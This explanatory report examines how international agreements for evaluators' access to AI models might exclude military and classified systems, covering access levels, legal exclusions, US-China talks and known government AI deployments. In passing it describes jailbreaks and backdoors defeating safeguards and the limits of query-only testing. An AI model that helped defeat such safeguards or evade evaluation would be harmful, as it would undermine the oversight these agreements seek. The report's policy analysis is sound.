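# Leaving military and classified AI out of model access agreements

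## What does it mean to leave military and classified AI out of an access agreement?

A model access arrangement is an agreement that lets an outside evaluator, acting for another state or for an international body, test or examine an AI model. Its usual aim is verification, which Harack, Trager and colleagues define in *Verification for International AI Governance* as any process by which member states can assess each other's compliance with an agreement. For example, two states might promise to keep off the market any model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon, and each would want a way to check that the other was complying. A civilian-only agreement grants such access to commercial and other civilian models but not to military, intelligence or classified ones. The withheld models and the computers that run them are the excluded systems.

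No two rival states appear to have signed a model access agreement. After their summit in late September 2026, the United States and China agreed to keep talking about advanced AI and to set up a channel for reporting dangerous incidents, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Experts told VOA that they did not expect the talks to extend to technological cooperation or comprehensive governance. In November the two presidents agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military AI decisions, but neither side explained how that would work, as Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Neither agreement, as reported, would give anyone access to a model. Discussion of civilian-only AI agreements therefore has to rely mostly on proposals and on the record of inspections in other fields.

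### Models, versions and chips

An AI model of this kind is essentially a very large file of numbers called weights. During training, a computer runs enormous amounts of data through the model and adjusts the weights until the outputs improve. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run and modify the model. The main training run produces a base model, from which the developer can make several versions. The developer can change the weights through further training on a smaller body of data, known as fine-tuning, or keep the same weights and put different safeguards around them.

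Safeguards are the trained refusals, filters and monitoring that stop a model from doing what it otherwise could. Developers layer them across training, release and later monitoring so that one failure does less damage, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). But in tests the report cites, sophisticated attackers got past the safeguards around half the time when they had ten attempts. Removing a filter gives the user access to abilities the model already had.

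Suppose, then, that a company trains one base model and makes four things from it.

- The *public version* carries the full set of safeguards, and anyone can subscribe to it.
- The *trusted-customer version* has the same weights with fewer safeguards, for laboratories and security firms that the company has vetted.
- The *defence version* has different weights, because the company fine-tuned it on a defence ministry's planning documents. The ministry uses it through the company's ordinary data centre.
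- The *classified copy* is an exact duplicate of the trusted-customer version, which the company has installed on a classified network for intelligence analysts.

The case is invented, but its first half has a close public parallel. The *System Card* (2026) from Anthropic, a US developer, covers two products "sharing identical model weights", Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Fable is for general use, and Mythos, which has looser safeguards in fields such as biology, is for vetted users.

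The remaining ingredient is compute, meaning the specialised chips, and the calculations done on them, needed to train and run large models. Harack and colleagues think it is easier to place checkable controls on chips than on data or algorithms, because chips are physical objects. When they wrote, creating one of the largest models took tens of thousands of leading chips and hundreds of millions of dollars, but someone who already had an openly available large model could make small changes to it on consumer hardware for thousands of dollars. A new base model therefore leaves a large footprint in money, electricity and floor space, while a fifth version of the company's existing model might leave hardly any.

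### How deep the evaluator may look

What an evaluator can learn depends on how much access to the model the agreement gives. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) uses three terms from software testing to describe levels of access. With black-box access, the evaluator sends queries and studies the outputs. Grey-box access adds some information about the model's inner workings. White-box access gives the evaluator full access to the model, including its weights.

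Query access alone is useful because it gives concrete evidence about the specific system under test, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues, and because the same tests still work when the developer changes the system's internal design. But an evaluator can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, and Casper and colleagues point out that query-only methods have proved unreliable at finding jailbreaks (inputs that defeat the safeguards) and backdoors (hidden behaviour triggered by particular inputs). The evaluator also can't examine a filter separately from the model behind it. If the public version refuses to explain how to culture a pathogen, the evaluator may not know whether the model lacks the knowledge or a filter blocked the question. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues,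 2026) makes the same criticism of testing only the product on sale. One remedy it lists is to let the evaluator query a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests, with the filters switched off.

An evaluator with partial internal information might see the probability that the model gives to each possible next word, or its activations, which are the intermediate values the network computes on the way to an answer. With the probabilities, the evaluator can directly estimate how often the model would do a given thing, whereas an evaluator with queries alone would have to sample it repeatedly. But Charnock and colleagues note that a skilled evaluator could also infer the model's size and architecture from the probabilities.

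An evaluator with the weights can also search systematically for inputs that break the model, study its internal mechanisms, and fine-tune it to bring out dormant abilities. But that evaluator could take a copy of the model. Casper and colleagues therefore describe a "de facto white-box" arrangement, in which the evaluator may run any process on the model indirectly but cannot copy the parameters. Between rival states, this is probably the deepest access anyone would offer, because a state that copied the other's model could use it as its own.

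Experts use the terms for levels of access inconsistently, which would matter a good deal in a treaty. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as white-box access, whereas Charnock and colleagues count fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data as grey-box. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses "grey-box" to mean access to logs, prompts and records of what the system did, but not to the model's internals. Charnock and colleagues treat access to the helpful-only version, a model without its refusals, as a form of black-box access, while *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) classes it as "outside-the-box" access, along with training data, source code and company documents. An agreement that promised only "black-box access" would therefore leave unclear whether the evaluator gets the helpful-only version. Drafters would do better to list each item and specify the time allowed.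 Charnock and colleagues report that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, and that outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, had about a week.

### Who the parties are

Harack and colleagues call the state that tries to show its compliance the Prover, and the state or international institution that judges the evidence the Verifier. In some agreements, every member is both a Prover and a Verifier.

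The Prover usually does not own the AI systems it would be showing. Civilian institutions have led frontier AI development, and a company typically holds the weights, servers and trade secrets. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, third-party access still depends on the developer's discretion and is often limited to queries. A government that promised foreign evaluators more access would have to get the company's consent or compel it by law.

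The company could not simply give the foreigners access. In the commentary *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, MacCarthy (2026) describes a de facto licensing regime in which US authorities use export controls to decide which models go to the general public, which go only to approved users, and which go to nobody. He sees China moving towards something similar. Domestic authorities can have access that foreigners lack. In The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*, the China technology analyst Poe Zhao explains that Chinese regulators can inspect the training data and algorithms of companies that offer generative AI to the public. The closest US idea is a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for an independent evaluator with employee-level access inside the laboratory, which US regulation does not require.

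In the invented case, the company may own the weights of the defence version, but the ministry will also want a say in who can query that model because it supplied the documents used to train it.

### Four ways to draw the line

Before negotiators could exclude military AI from an access agreement, they would have to agree on what makes a system military, and there are at least four possible criteria.

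An agreement can define the exclusion **by builder**, leaving out any AI that the armed forces, the intelligence services or bodies under the state's direct authority built for military or classified purposes. This rule is comparatively easy to apply, because records usually show who trained a model. It excludes nothing in the invented case, since the company made all four models. If the ministry's own engineers had done the fine-tuning, the parties could argue over whether adapting a model counts as building one.

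An agreement can exclude military and classified AI by purpose, as some laws already do. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), the EU's AI Act excludes systems on the market exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, and comparable exceptions recur across the countries in its sample. An exclusion based on the purpose of each use would cover the defence version and the classified copy. An exclusion based on the purpose of the product is less clear, because the classified copy is the same product that the company sells to laboratories, and so is hardly "exclusively" military. Purpose is also difficult to see from outside. Harack and colleagues set aside agreements that rest solely on declared intent, on the ground that nobody can verify them.

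**By network or site.** Here the agreement leaves out anything that runs on a classified network or inside a protected facility. Commercial AI is already moving onto such networks. According to the US War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, eight companies have agreed to deploy their AI on the department's classified systems. Breaking Defense (2026) explains that these systems include networks for secret data. In the invented case, this exclusion removes only the classified copy. The defence version stays open to access because it runs in the company's own data centre, even though its content is easily the most military of the four. A commercial computing hall inside the fence of a military base, however, would be left out. Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep AI facilities away from other sensitive equipment, partly so that later inspections remain possible.

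**By version.** The parties attach a list of the versions that evaluators can test, or of those they can't. If the list closes only the defence version, the classified copy counts as open, because it is the trusted-customer version running at a classified site. If the two are in fact identical, an evaluator could test the model at the company's offices without going to the classified site. A stricter list could open only the public version and close the other three. Either way, the parties need consistent descriptions of the versions, and developers do not always supply them. Anthropic's card describes the safeguards on Mythos 5.1 as "more permissive" in one place and says elsewhere that the model has none.

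| | By builder | By purpose of use | By network or site | By version, with the defence version closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public version | open | open | open | open |
| Trusted-customer version | open | open | open | open |
| Defence version | open | excluded | open | excluded |
| Classified copy | open | excluded | excluded | open, through its twin at the company |

No two columns agree. They would agree if a military laboratory trained its own model, for its own use, on its own network, and gave it a name that no other model had. They differ because armed forces increasingly rely on commercial cloud computing and commercial base models. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) says this dependence dangerously blurs the line between civilian and military assets.

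The lines also differ in how easily a state could move a model behind them. A government could hide the trusted-customer version behind a network line just by installing it on a classified server and withdrawing it everywhere else. Light fine-tuning and a new name might be enough to get a model behind a version line, and a new contract might be enough for a purpose line. Getting behind a builder line would require training a base model from scratch, at least if the agreement says that fine-tuning doesn't count as building. The builder line is therefore the hardest to abuse, but it also gives the least protection, and almost none to a defence ministry that buys its AI from companies. A cautious government would more likely ask for several lines and exclude any model that falls behind at least one of them. In the invented case, purpose and network lines together would exclude the defence version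 and the classified copy, but the agreement would still cover a public product with the same weights as one of them.

That outcome raises two questions, and the value of a civilian-only agreement depends on the answers. Why do states want to leave out military and classified systems, when those may be the ones a rival fears most? And what can an evaluator who sees only the commercial models still verify?

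## Which laws, agreements and talks already leave military AI out?

Governments have already had to write exclusions for military AI in contexts other than model access. The main examples are two European instruments, national laws in South Korea and China, and a UN resolution. Most of them define the exclusion by a system's purpose. They differ more in who decides that a system is excluded and whether anyone can challenge that decision.

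### The EU's AI Act

The EU's exclusion is the most carefully worded. Article 2(3) of the AI Act, as reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, exempts AI systems to the extent that they are marketed or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption applies to any type of entity, so it can cover a private contractor as well as an army.

The word "exclusively" matters because so many models have both civilian and military users. Recital 24, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles, covers these mixed cases. The text at artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24* bases the exclusion partly on the EU treaty's rule that national security belongs to the member states. Under the recital, a company that markets a system for both military and civilian purposes must comply with the Act, but the armed forces' use of that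 system for military purposes stays outside it. If a system made for the military is later used for a civilian purpose, even temporarily, whoever uses it that way must make sure it complies.

In the invented case of one company and four models, the defence version would probably fall outside the Act, since the company made it only for the ministry. The classified copy is the same product the company sells to laboratories, so the company has to meet the Act's requirements for that product. But a regulator could not use the Act to ask what the intelligence analysts do with their copy, because the exclusion depends on the activity the model is used for.

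The exclusion is also narrower than it looks, because it refers to AI *systems*, and the Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI *models*, which are in effect base models. Those rules allow the European Commission to evaluate a general-purpose model and to ask the company for access to it through a programming interface, or for access to its source code. This is the closest any of these texts comes to a right of model access, although a regulator exercises it over a company selling in its own market, not over another state. A company that sold its model to the public would find it hard to argue that a defence contract exempted the model from those rules.

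The Act has no procedure for claiming the military exclusion, so in practice the company or government body makes the first judgement by treating the Act as inapplicable. A regulator that disagrees can open an investigation, and the dispute can go to the courts and finally to the EU's Court of Justice. But Article 2(3) also protects the member states' powers over national security, whichever body they entrust with the work, so a regulator that asked for evidence of a military purpose might well be told that it had no authority to ask.

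It is unclear how far the courts would accept that answer. A contribution to Verfassungsblog's debate on the Act and security law raises the possibility that a future ruling will bring the exclusion back into line with earlier case law. In 2020, in disputes over communications data, the Court of Justice held that when a government places duties on private companies, it cannot exempt those duties from EU law merely by citing national security. The same contribution points out that national security and public security are hard to tell apart. This matters because the Act covers ordinary policing but not national security, and a tool for tracking terrorist suspects could plausibly belong to either.

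### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU and has more members, has a Framework Convention on AI that commits its parties to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Article 3 contains three exclusions that work in different ways.

Parties do not have to apply the convention to activities related to protecting their national security interests. National defence is entirely outside the convention, a rule that the European Commission (2025) traces to the Council's founding statute. A party could therefore choose to apply the convention to its intelligence service, but could not extend it to its army's AI.

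The national security exclusion in the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI is much broader than the EU's. It covers activities "related to" the protection of national security interests, without the word "exclusively", so it largely avoids the EU's problem with mixed cases. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls it a blanket exemption and notes that, according to the convention's explanatory report, it applies to every type of entity. A company's work adapting a model for an intelligence agency would very likely be excluded, even if the company sold the same model to everyone else.

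Each party to the convention decides for itself, at least at first, what its national security interests are. If another party thought the claim was abusive, it could negotiate or raise the matter at the Conference of the Parties, the meeting where member states follow up on the convention. It could not take the dispute to court without the other side's consent. The convention still requires excluded national security activities to respect international human rights law and democratic institutions. Someone who suffered unlawful surveillance might therefore have a human rights claim under other treaties. But that claim would concern the harm, and a court could decide it without anyone examining the model.

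The convention's third exclusion, which is unrelated to the military, covers research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing itself could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A company's most capable model is often unreleased, so an access agreement that borrowed this wording would leave out that model even if it were entirely civilian.

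### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, uses a test of purpose close to the EU's. It does not apply to AI used solely for national defence or national security, and it leaves the executive to define the details by presidential decree. This gives companies more certainty than the EU's case-by-case judgement, but the government could widen the exclusion without going back to the legislature. Korean courts can review whether a decree is lawful when a case depends on it, so probably only someone with a case of their own could challenge the definition.

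China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI have a similar effect to a military exemption, although China has no single AI statute that contains one. The measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, and not to organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. A firm that built models only for the People's Liberation Army would therefore be outside the measures, and beyond the regulators' inspections of training data and algorithms, without having to claim an exemption.

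Article 54 of China's Data Security Law leaves the protection of military data to the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. This rule draws the line by institution, so it resembles the builder line. The military authorities write the rules for their own data, and no civilian agency has to judge what the data is for. Outsiders have little chance of contesting the result, because Chinese administrative courts do not hear suits over acts of state in national defence.

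If negotiators started from their domestic law, a European delegation would tend to ask what a system is for and a Chinese delegation who is responsible for it. A treaty that simply excluded "military AI" would let each side apply its own test, so they could reach different conclusions about whether the treaty covers a commercial model on a military network.

### The United Nations

The UN General Assembly deals with military and non-military AI separately. In August 2025 it created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Under the Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the resolution and both bodies' activities are "limited to the non-military domain".

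This limit grew as the resolution was drafted. In the second revision, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), the words "non-military domain" described only the commitments in the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement that had called for the two bodies. The third revision applied the words to the resolution itself, where the wording became "focuses on" non-military AI. The final version replaced "focuses on" with "limited to" and extended the limit to whatever the Panel and the Dialogue do. Under the second revision, panel members could have taken up a military question by arguing that nothing in their own mandate forbade it, but that argument would be hard to make now. The UN General Assembly adopted the final text without a vote, so no government opposed it strongly enough to force one.

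The limit depends on purpose and appears in the preamble, but the resolution neither defines "military" nor gives anyone the job of deciding what counts. The 40 members of the Panel will presumably decide for themselves when they choose what to write about, as will the co-chairs of each Dialogue when they identify its main topics. For example, if a commercial model became very good at finding flaws in software, the Panel could report that criminals might misuse it. The Panel would have a weaker basis for discussing how a military cyber command might use the same model, although the ability is the same and the evidence might come from the same tests. A government that objected to the Panel's choice would have no appeal procedure, but it could press for different terms when the General Assembly reviews the Global Digital Compact at its eighty-second session.

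The limit has little effect on verification for now, because neither body can verify anything. Panel members serve in a personal capacity and assess existing research, and the resolution gives them no right to test a model or demand documents. The limit would matter far more if states later gave the Panel, or a successor, a testing role and kept the same wording. Some academic proposals would start with a similar limit, including one from 2023 for an international organisation that covers only civilian AI.

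The UN General Assembly's separate resolution on military AI, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications*, reverses the scope of the first. It covers AI systems from design and testing through sale and procurement to decommissioning, and it expressly leaves out the civilian domain. A defence ministry's purchase of a commercial model falls under this resolution, while the civilian training run that gave the model its abilities falls under the other. Neither resolution provides for anyone to study how civilian training leads to military purchases.

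### Declarations on military AI

Outside the UN, governments have dealt with military AI mainly through non-binding declarations. The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it, but not China or Russia. Endorsing states pledge to review the legality of their military AI, have senior officials oversee the uses with the most serious consequences, test systems throughout their life cycles, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. They also pledge to publish appropriate information about these practices, but each state decides what is appropriate. In the United States, presidential memoranda set much of the policy on national-security AI, so the executive would be describing rules that it wrote and can change.

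A series of summits on responsible AI in the military domain began the same year. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed a declaration of 20 principles, which include human responsibility for AI-enabled weapons and clear chains of command. Germany, France, the United Kingdom, South Korea and Ukraine signed. China did not, and neither did the United States, which had sponsored the 2023 declaration. The signatories agreed to share information about their national oversight only where national security allows it.

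Both declarations cover military AI but rely on each state's word. They have no inspectors, no independent body to receive reports, and no provision for one state to test another's systems. The arrangements with some means of enforcement, such as the AI Act, leave military AI out.

### The US-China talks of 2026

The talks between the United States and China are the closest two rivals have come to negotiating about advanced AI. In May 2026, at the time of President Trump's state visit, Beijing confirmed that the two countries would hold a formal dialogue, according to the South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026). The newspaper reported that both governments were worried about misuse by terrorists and criminal gangs, a shared danger that comes largely from models on the open market.

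After the September summit, the White House published a fact sheet on what it called the Super Intelligence Dialogue ("super intelligence", or "SI", is Trump's preferred term for AI). Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the dialogue is to cover "risks and benefits related to SI". Unlike the UN's wording, that phrase doesn't exclude military AI, though it doesn't clearly include it either. Berkowitz also found it unclear which incidents would justify using the incident channel and what each side would have to disclose.

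It is unclear whether a government would use the channel to report an accident in one of its own military systems. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring the major companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. A channel that depended on company reports would probably cover commercial failures and miss classified ones. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders. Her test is based on what the incident damages, so a state could apply it without revealing much about the model that caused the damage. A government that wants to keep its military models secret but avoid an accidental war may find this kind of rule more acceptable.

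The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went a little further on 10 November in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations. The Treasury released the speech as prepared for delivery, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). Bessent said the two sides expected to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). They had not yet agreed to do so, and the exchange would concern methods. Two governments can explain to each other how they test for dangerous biological knowledge without sharing results or giving access to their models. Common methods would still be useful, because each side would know what the other meant by a claim that a model had passed. "Before their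 release" points to models that companies intend to put on the market, so it would not seem to cover an intelligence agency's models, which are not released.

Other US policy was moving in the opposite direction. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) that on 16 November the Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, over the objections of two Chinese ministries.

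Three days later Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, and the accounts of what they agreed about military AI do not match. Bessent told CNBC that humans should always take part in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports both this and the version from Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, in which Xi called for the two countries to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. The quoted Chinese wording does not mention the military. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks included the understanding on military AI.

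Diplomatic habit is unlikely to explain that omission. In November 2024 Xi and President Biden affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reported that both the White House statement and the official Chinese summary included the point. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, China, Russia and the United States issued a written declaration on reducing nuclear risks, which Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) describes. Either the two governments had not agreed on wording about military AI, or at least one of them did not want to be held to it.

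Bessent's version is ambiguous because its first half covers *any* military decision and its second half covers only *major* military actions, so it is unclear whether a drone could choose a minor target by itself. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions stay with people, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. A written text could fix the ambiguity, but the promise would still be hard to check. Testing the model would not show whether officers really weigh its recommendations before approving them, because that depends on military procedure.

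On 20 November Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. According to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), nobody had given details of what the guardrails would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. Days earlier, in Shenzhen, Trump had said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", VOA reported. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade economist, told Global Times that Washington seemed to want the two countries to manage risks together while the United States kept its technological lead.

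None of the commitments reported by late November 2026 gives either country access to the other's military or commercial models. The presidents expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said after the September summit that its limited results might already be close to the most the relationship could bear.

Liu Chong, of the state-affiliated China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, has argued that the two countries need not share model parameters. Parameters are in effect the weights, so his view would still leave room to negotiate query access, or even the "de facto white-box" arrangement.

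## What AI do governments hold that an inspector of commercial models would not see?

Outsiders know about military and classified AI systems mainly from contracts, press releases, court papers and remarks by a few officials. These sources suggest that most of the advanced systems began as commercial models. There appears to be no public evidence that any state has trained a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) for its own use.

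The known cases differ from commercial models by degrees, and a scale of four steps covers them:

1. *Same weights on a closed network.* The state runs an exact copy of a commercial model on machines that outsiders cannot reach.
2. *Fewer safeguards.* The model refuses less often, or runs without some of the usual filters.
3. *Further training on secret data.* Someone has fine-tuned the commercial model on classified or military material.
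4. *Separate training by the state.* The state, or a contractor working only for it, has trained a new base model.

The scale measures how much a model differs from the commercial version, not how dangerous it is. An unaltered copy can still work on secret documents that a user pastes in or a search tool fetches, without any change to its weights.

### The Pentagon's commercial models

The United States has published more about its military AI than any other major power. The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, set out its AI strategy in a memo of 9 January. Secretary Pete Hegseth tells the chief digital and AI office to arrange deliveries so that the department can deploy the latest models "within 30 days of public release", and makes this a primary criterion for future purchases. Under this plan, the armed forces would use much the same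 models as the public, about a month later. The memo also refers to special initiatives in a classified annex.

In practice, deliveries have sometimes taken much longer. The Pentagon announced on 9 February that ChatGPT would join GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform (MeriTalk, *DOD Adds ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*), but officials did not announce its arrival until 31 August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Any model OpenAI released in the first half of the year therefore reached the platform's users well over 30 days after its release, although other parts of the department may have had it sooner.

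GenAI.mil, which opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, is the most widely used of these systems and probably the least secret. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026) explains that it handles data up to Impact Level 5, the Pentagon's category for sensitive but unclassified information. The tasks OpenAI listed for its version of ChatGPT on the platform are mostly office work, such as summarising policy documents and drafting contracts. ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Partners With OpenAI to Add ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* reports that OpenAI calls this version "custom". That could mean different weights, lighter safeguards or just a separate installation, so the system's place on the scale is uncertain.

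The user numbers all come from the Pentagon and are not entirely consistent. Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*, reported that the platform had 1.3 million users in May 2026 and 1.7 million by July. Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*, quotes James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary, who also gave a total of 1.7 million on 22 September and said that about half a million people used generative AI almost daily. Two days later, Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported more users in a single week than Mazol had given for everyone who had ever used the platform. Mazol may have been repeating the July number, or the two figures may have been counted differently. Even on Mazol's lower total, more than half of the department's roughly three million personnel have tried the platform. When the second Trump administration began,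 about 80,000 people in the department were using generative AI.

In May 2026, SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle agreed to deploy their technology on networks with higher classification levels: Impact Level 6, for secret data, and Impact Level 7, for top-secret and other highly sensitive work. The eight agreements do not necessarily cover eight models. The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, described the group as a mixture of open-source developers, proprietary model companies and infrastructure providers such as Microsoft and Amazon.

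It is harder to say which of these companies' models already run on classified networks. A spokesperson told Breaking Defense that when the Pentagon announced the agreements, some companies were on contract and others were still finalising details. In July Edwards, citing another outlet, wrote that seven of the eight were already operating at both classified levels. In September, however, Mazol said the department was still "going to proliferate" frontier models onto its secret and top-secret networks and into special access programmes, which have even tighter controls. The evidence for the agreements is very good, but the evidence for widespread classified use is weaker, at least for the newer suppliers.

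The open-source developers Michael mentions affect how much of this AI there could be. If a company publishes a model's weights, government engineers can copy them onto a secret network and fine-tune them there, and the company may never learn that a military version exists. The supplier of a proprietary model at least knows that it delivered a copy.

### The copy at Los Alamos

The clearest public example of the first step is at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, which works on US nuclear weapons. OpenAI first announced that, with Microsoft, it would install o1 or another of its "o-series" reasoning models on the laboratory's Venado supercomputer. The laboratory moved Venado to a classified network in 2025. On 28 August that year, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) reported that the machine was running o3. *NNSA's Los Alamos National Laboratory launches frontier AI models*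 (2025), a release from the National Nuclear Security Administration, the government agency that oversees the laboratory, mentions the latest o-series models but does not name o3.

Most customers use OpenAI's models by sending questions to the company's servers, and never hold a copy. A machine on a classified network can't work that way unless the servers are on the same network, so the weights of o3 are very likely on Venado itself. Los Alamos therefore holds a working copy, which its researchers share with those from Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. Who legally controls the copy, and whether the researchers may fine-tune it, do not appear to be public.

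An inspector of OpenAI's products could have tested o3 at the time, because it was also available to the public. OpenAI had released a newer model, GPT-5, three weeks earlier. OpenAI has since referred to "advanced reasoning models" on Venado without naming them, so the laboratory may have replaced o3.

### The disputed OpenAI document

A government can negotiate a contract that permits more uses of a model, or it can obtain a model that has had less training to refuse. Public debate often confuses the two. The January memo takes the first approach, ordering officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts within 180 days and to use models free from usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. But a contract doesn't change how a model behaves, so a model trained to decline questions about targeting may still decline them under the most permissive contract.

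A document released in a freedom-of-information lawsuit suggests that the Pentagon sought the second as well. According to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), the document, version number P00003, expands a 2025 prototype deal worth up to $200 million. It requires OpenAI, among other things, to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models", which it defines as models that are designed for national-security uses and "have minimal refusal rates". The released text does not say which requests the models should stop refusing.

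OpenAI and the Pentagon both deny that the signed contract contains this wording. OpenAI's spokesperson said the document appeared to be an earlier Pentagon draft, and that the company had rejected the language and the department had agreed to remove it. A Pentagon spokesperson said the phrase is not in any active contract with OpenAI.

There are some reasons to doubt that account. The Intercept had asked only for final documents, and none of those it received was marked as a draft. A separate page shows that both parties signed a version, P00003, on 6 February. A government lawyer first confirmed that the disputed text was the executed version, withdrew that confirmation within hours, and said some days later that the text was not final. The lawyer promised to provide the correct document but did not say when.

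Even by OpenAI's account, the Pentagon asked for a model that seldom refuses. It is unknown whether the Pentagon got one. The denials concern a phrase, and a contract could provide for fewer refusals using different wording. On 27 February, OpenAI signed a later update to allow use on classified networks. The update has a section with the same heading about Mission Models, but the government redacted all the text under it.

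Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that the phrase probably meant few or no safeguards. It could also mean that OpenAI would remove only certain refusals. The consumer version of ChatGPT declined when The Intercept asked it to prioritise drone-strike targets, and a defence ministry would want that refusal gone. OpenAI could remove it and keep the refusals about making nerve agents. Removing most safeguards or only a few would lower the refusal rate, so the phrase doesn't show how many such a model would have lost.

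The limits OpenAI has made public are contractual. It published a provision that the department understands to prohibit deliberate surveillance of US persons. A provision like this restricts officials, so an evaluator would learn nothing about it by testing the model.

### Claude Gov and the dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic's Claude Gov models are the best-documented government versions. When the company announced them in June 2025, it said agencies at the highest level of US national security were already using them, and only people working in classified environments had access. It also said that, compared with its ordinary models, they refused less when handling classified material, understood intelligence and defence documents better, and were stronger in languages important to national security.

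The first difference puts Claude Gov on the second step of the scale. The others make further training likely, because removing filters doesn't usually improve a model's command of a language. But Anthropic could have done that training on unclassified text. It said it built the models based on feedback from government customers, which does not establish that it trained them on secret data.

The Pentagon started using Claude in 2024, according to a court order in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). For a time, Anthropic was the only one of the Pentagon's original GenAI.mil partners whose models were also used in classified work, through the software company Palantir. The Pentagon then asked to use Claude for "all lawful uses". According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens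 Federal AI Procurement*, Anthropic objected to two of them, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The talks failed, and on 3 March 2026 Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for foreign adversaries.

Anthropic sued twice because the government had used two statutes. In August a federal judge in California ruled that one designation was illegal and retaliatory (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse thought the full court would probably agree to rehear it (2026, *The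 D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

In the litigation, the government argued that Anthropic could tamper with Claude Gov after delivery, but it dropped that claim, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The court relied instead on the fact that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates. The judges also cited tasks that the model had reportedly refused, and the law firm notes that Anthropic later resolved those problems. So the company probably can't access the classified copy directly, but it has shaped that copy's behaviour through training and has changed it when the customer complained. An evaluator with access to the company might learn a good deal about the government version from those changes, if the company were free to discuss them.

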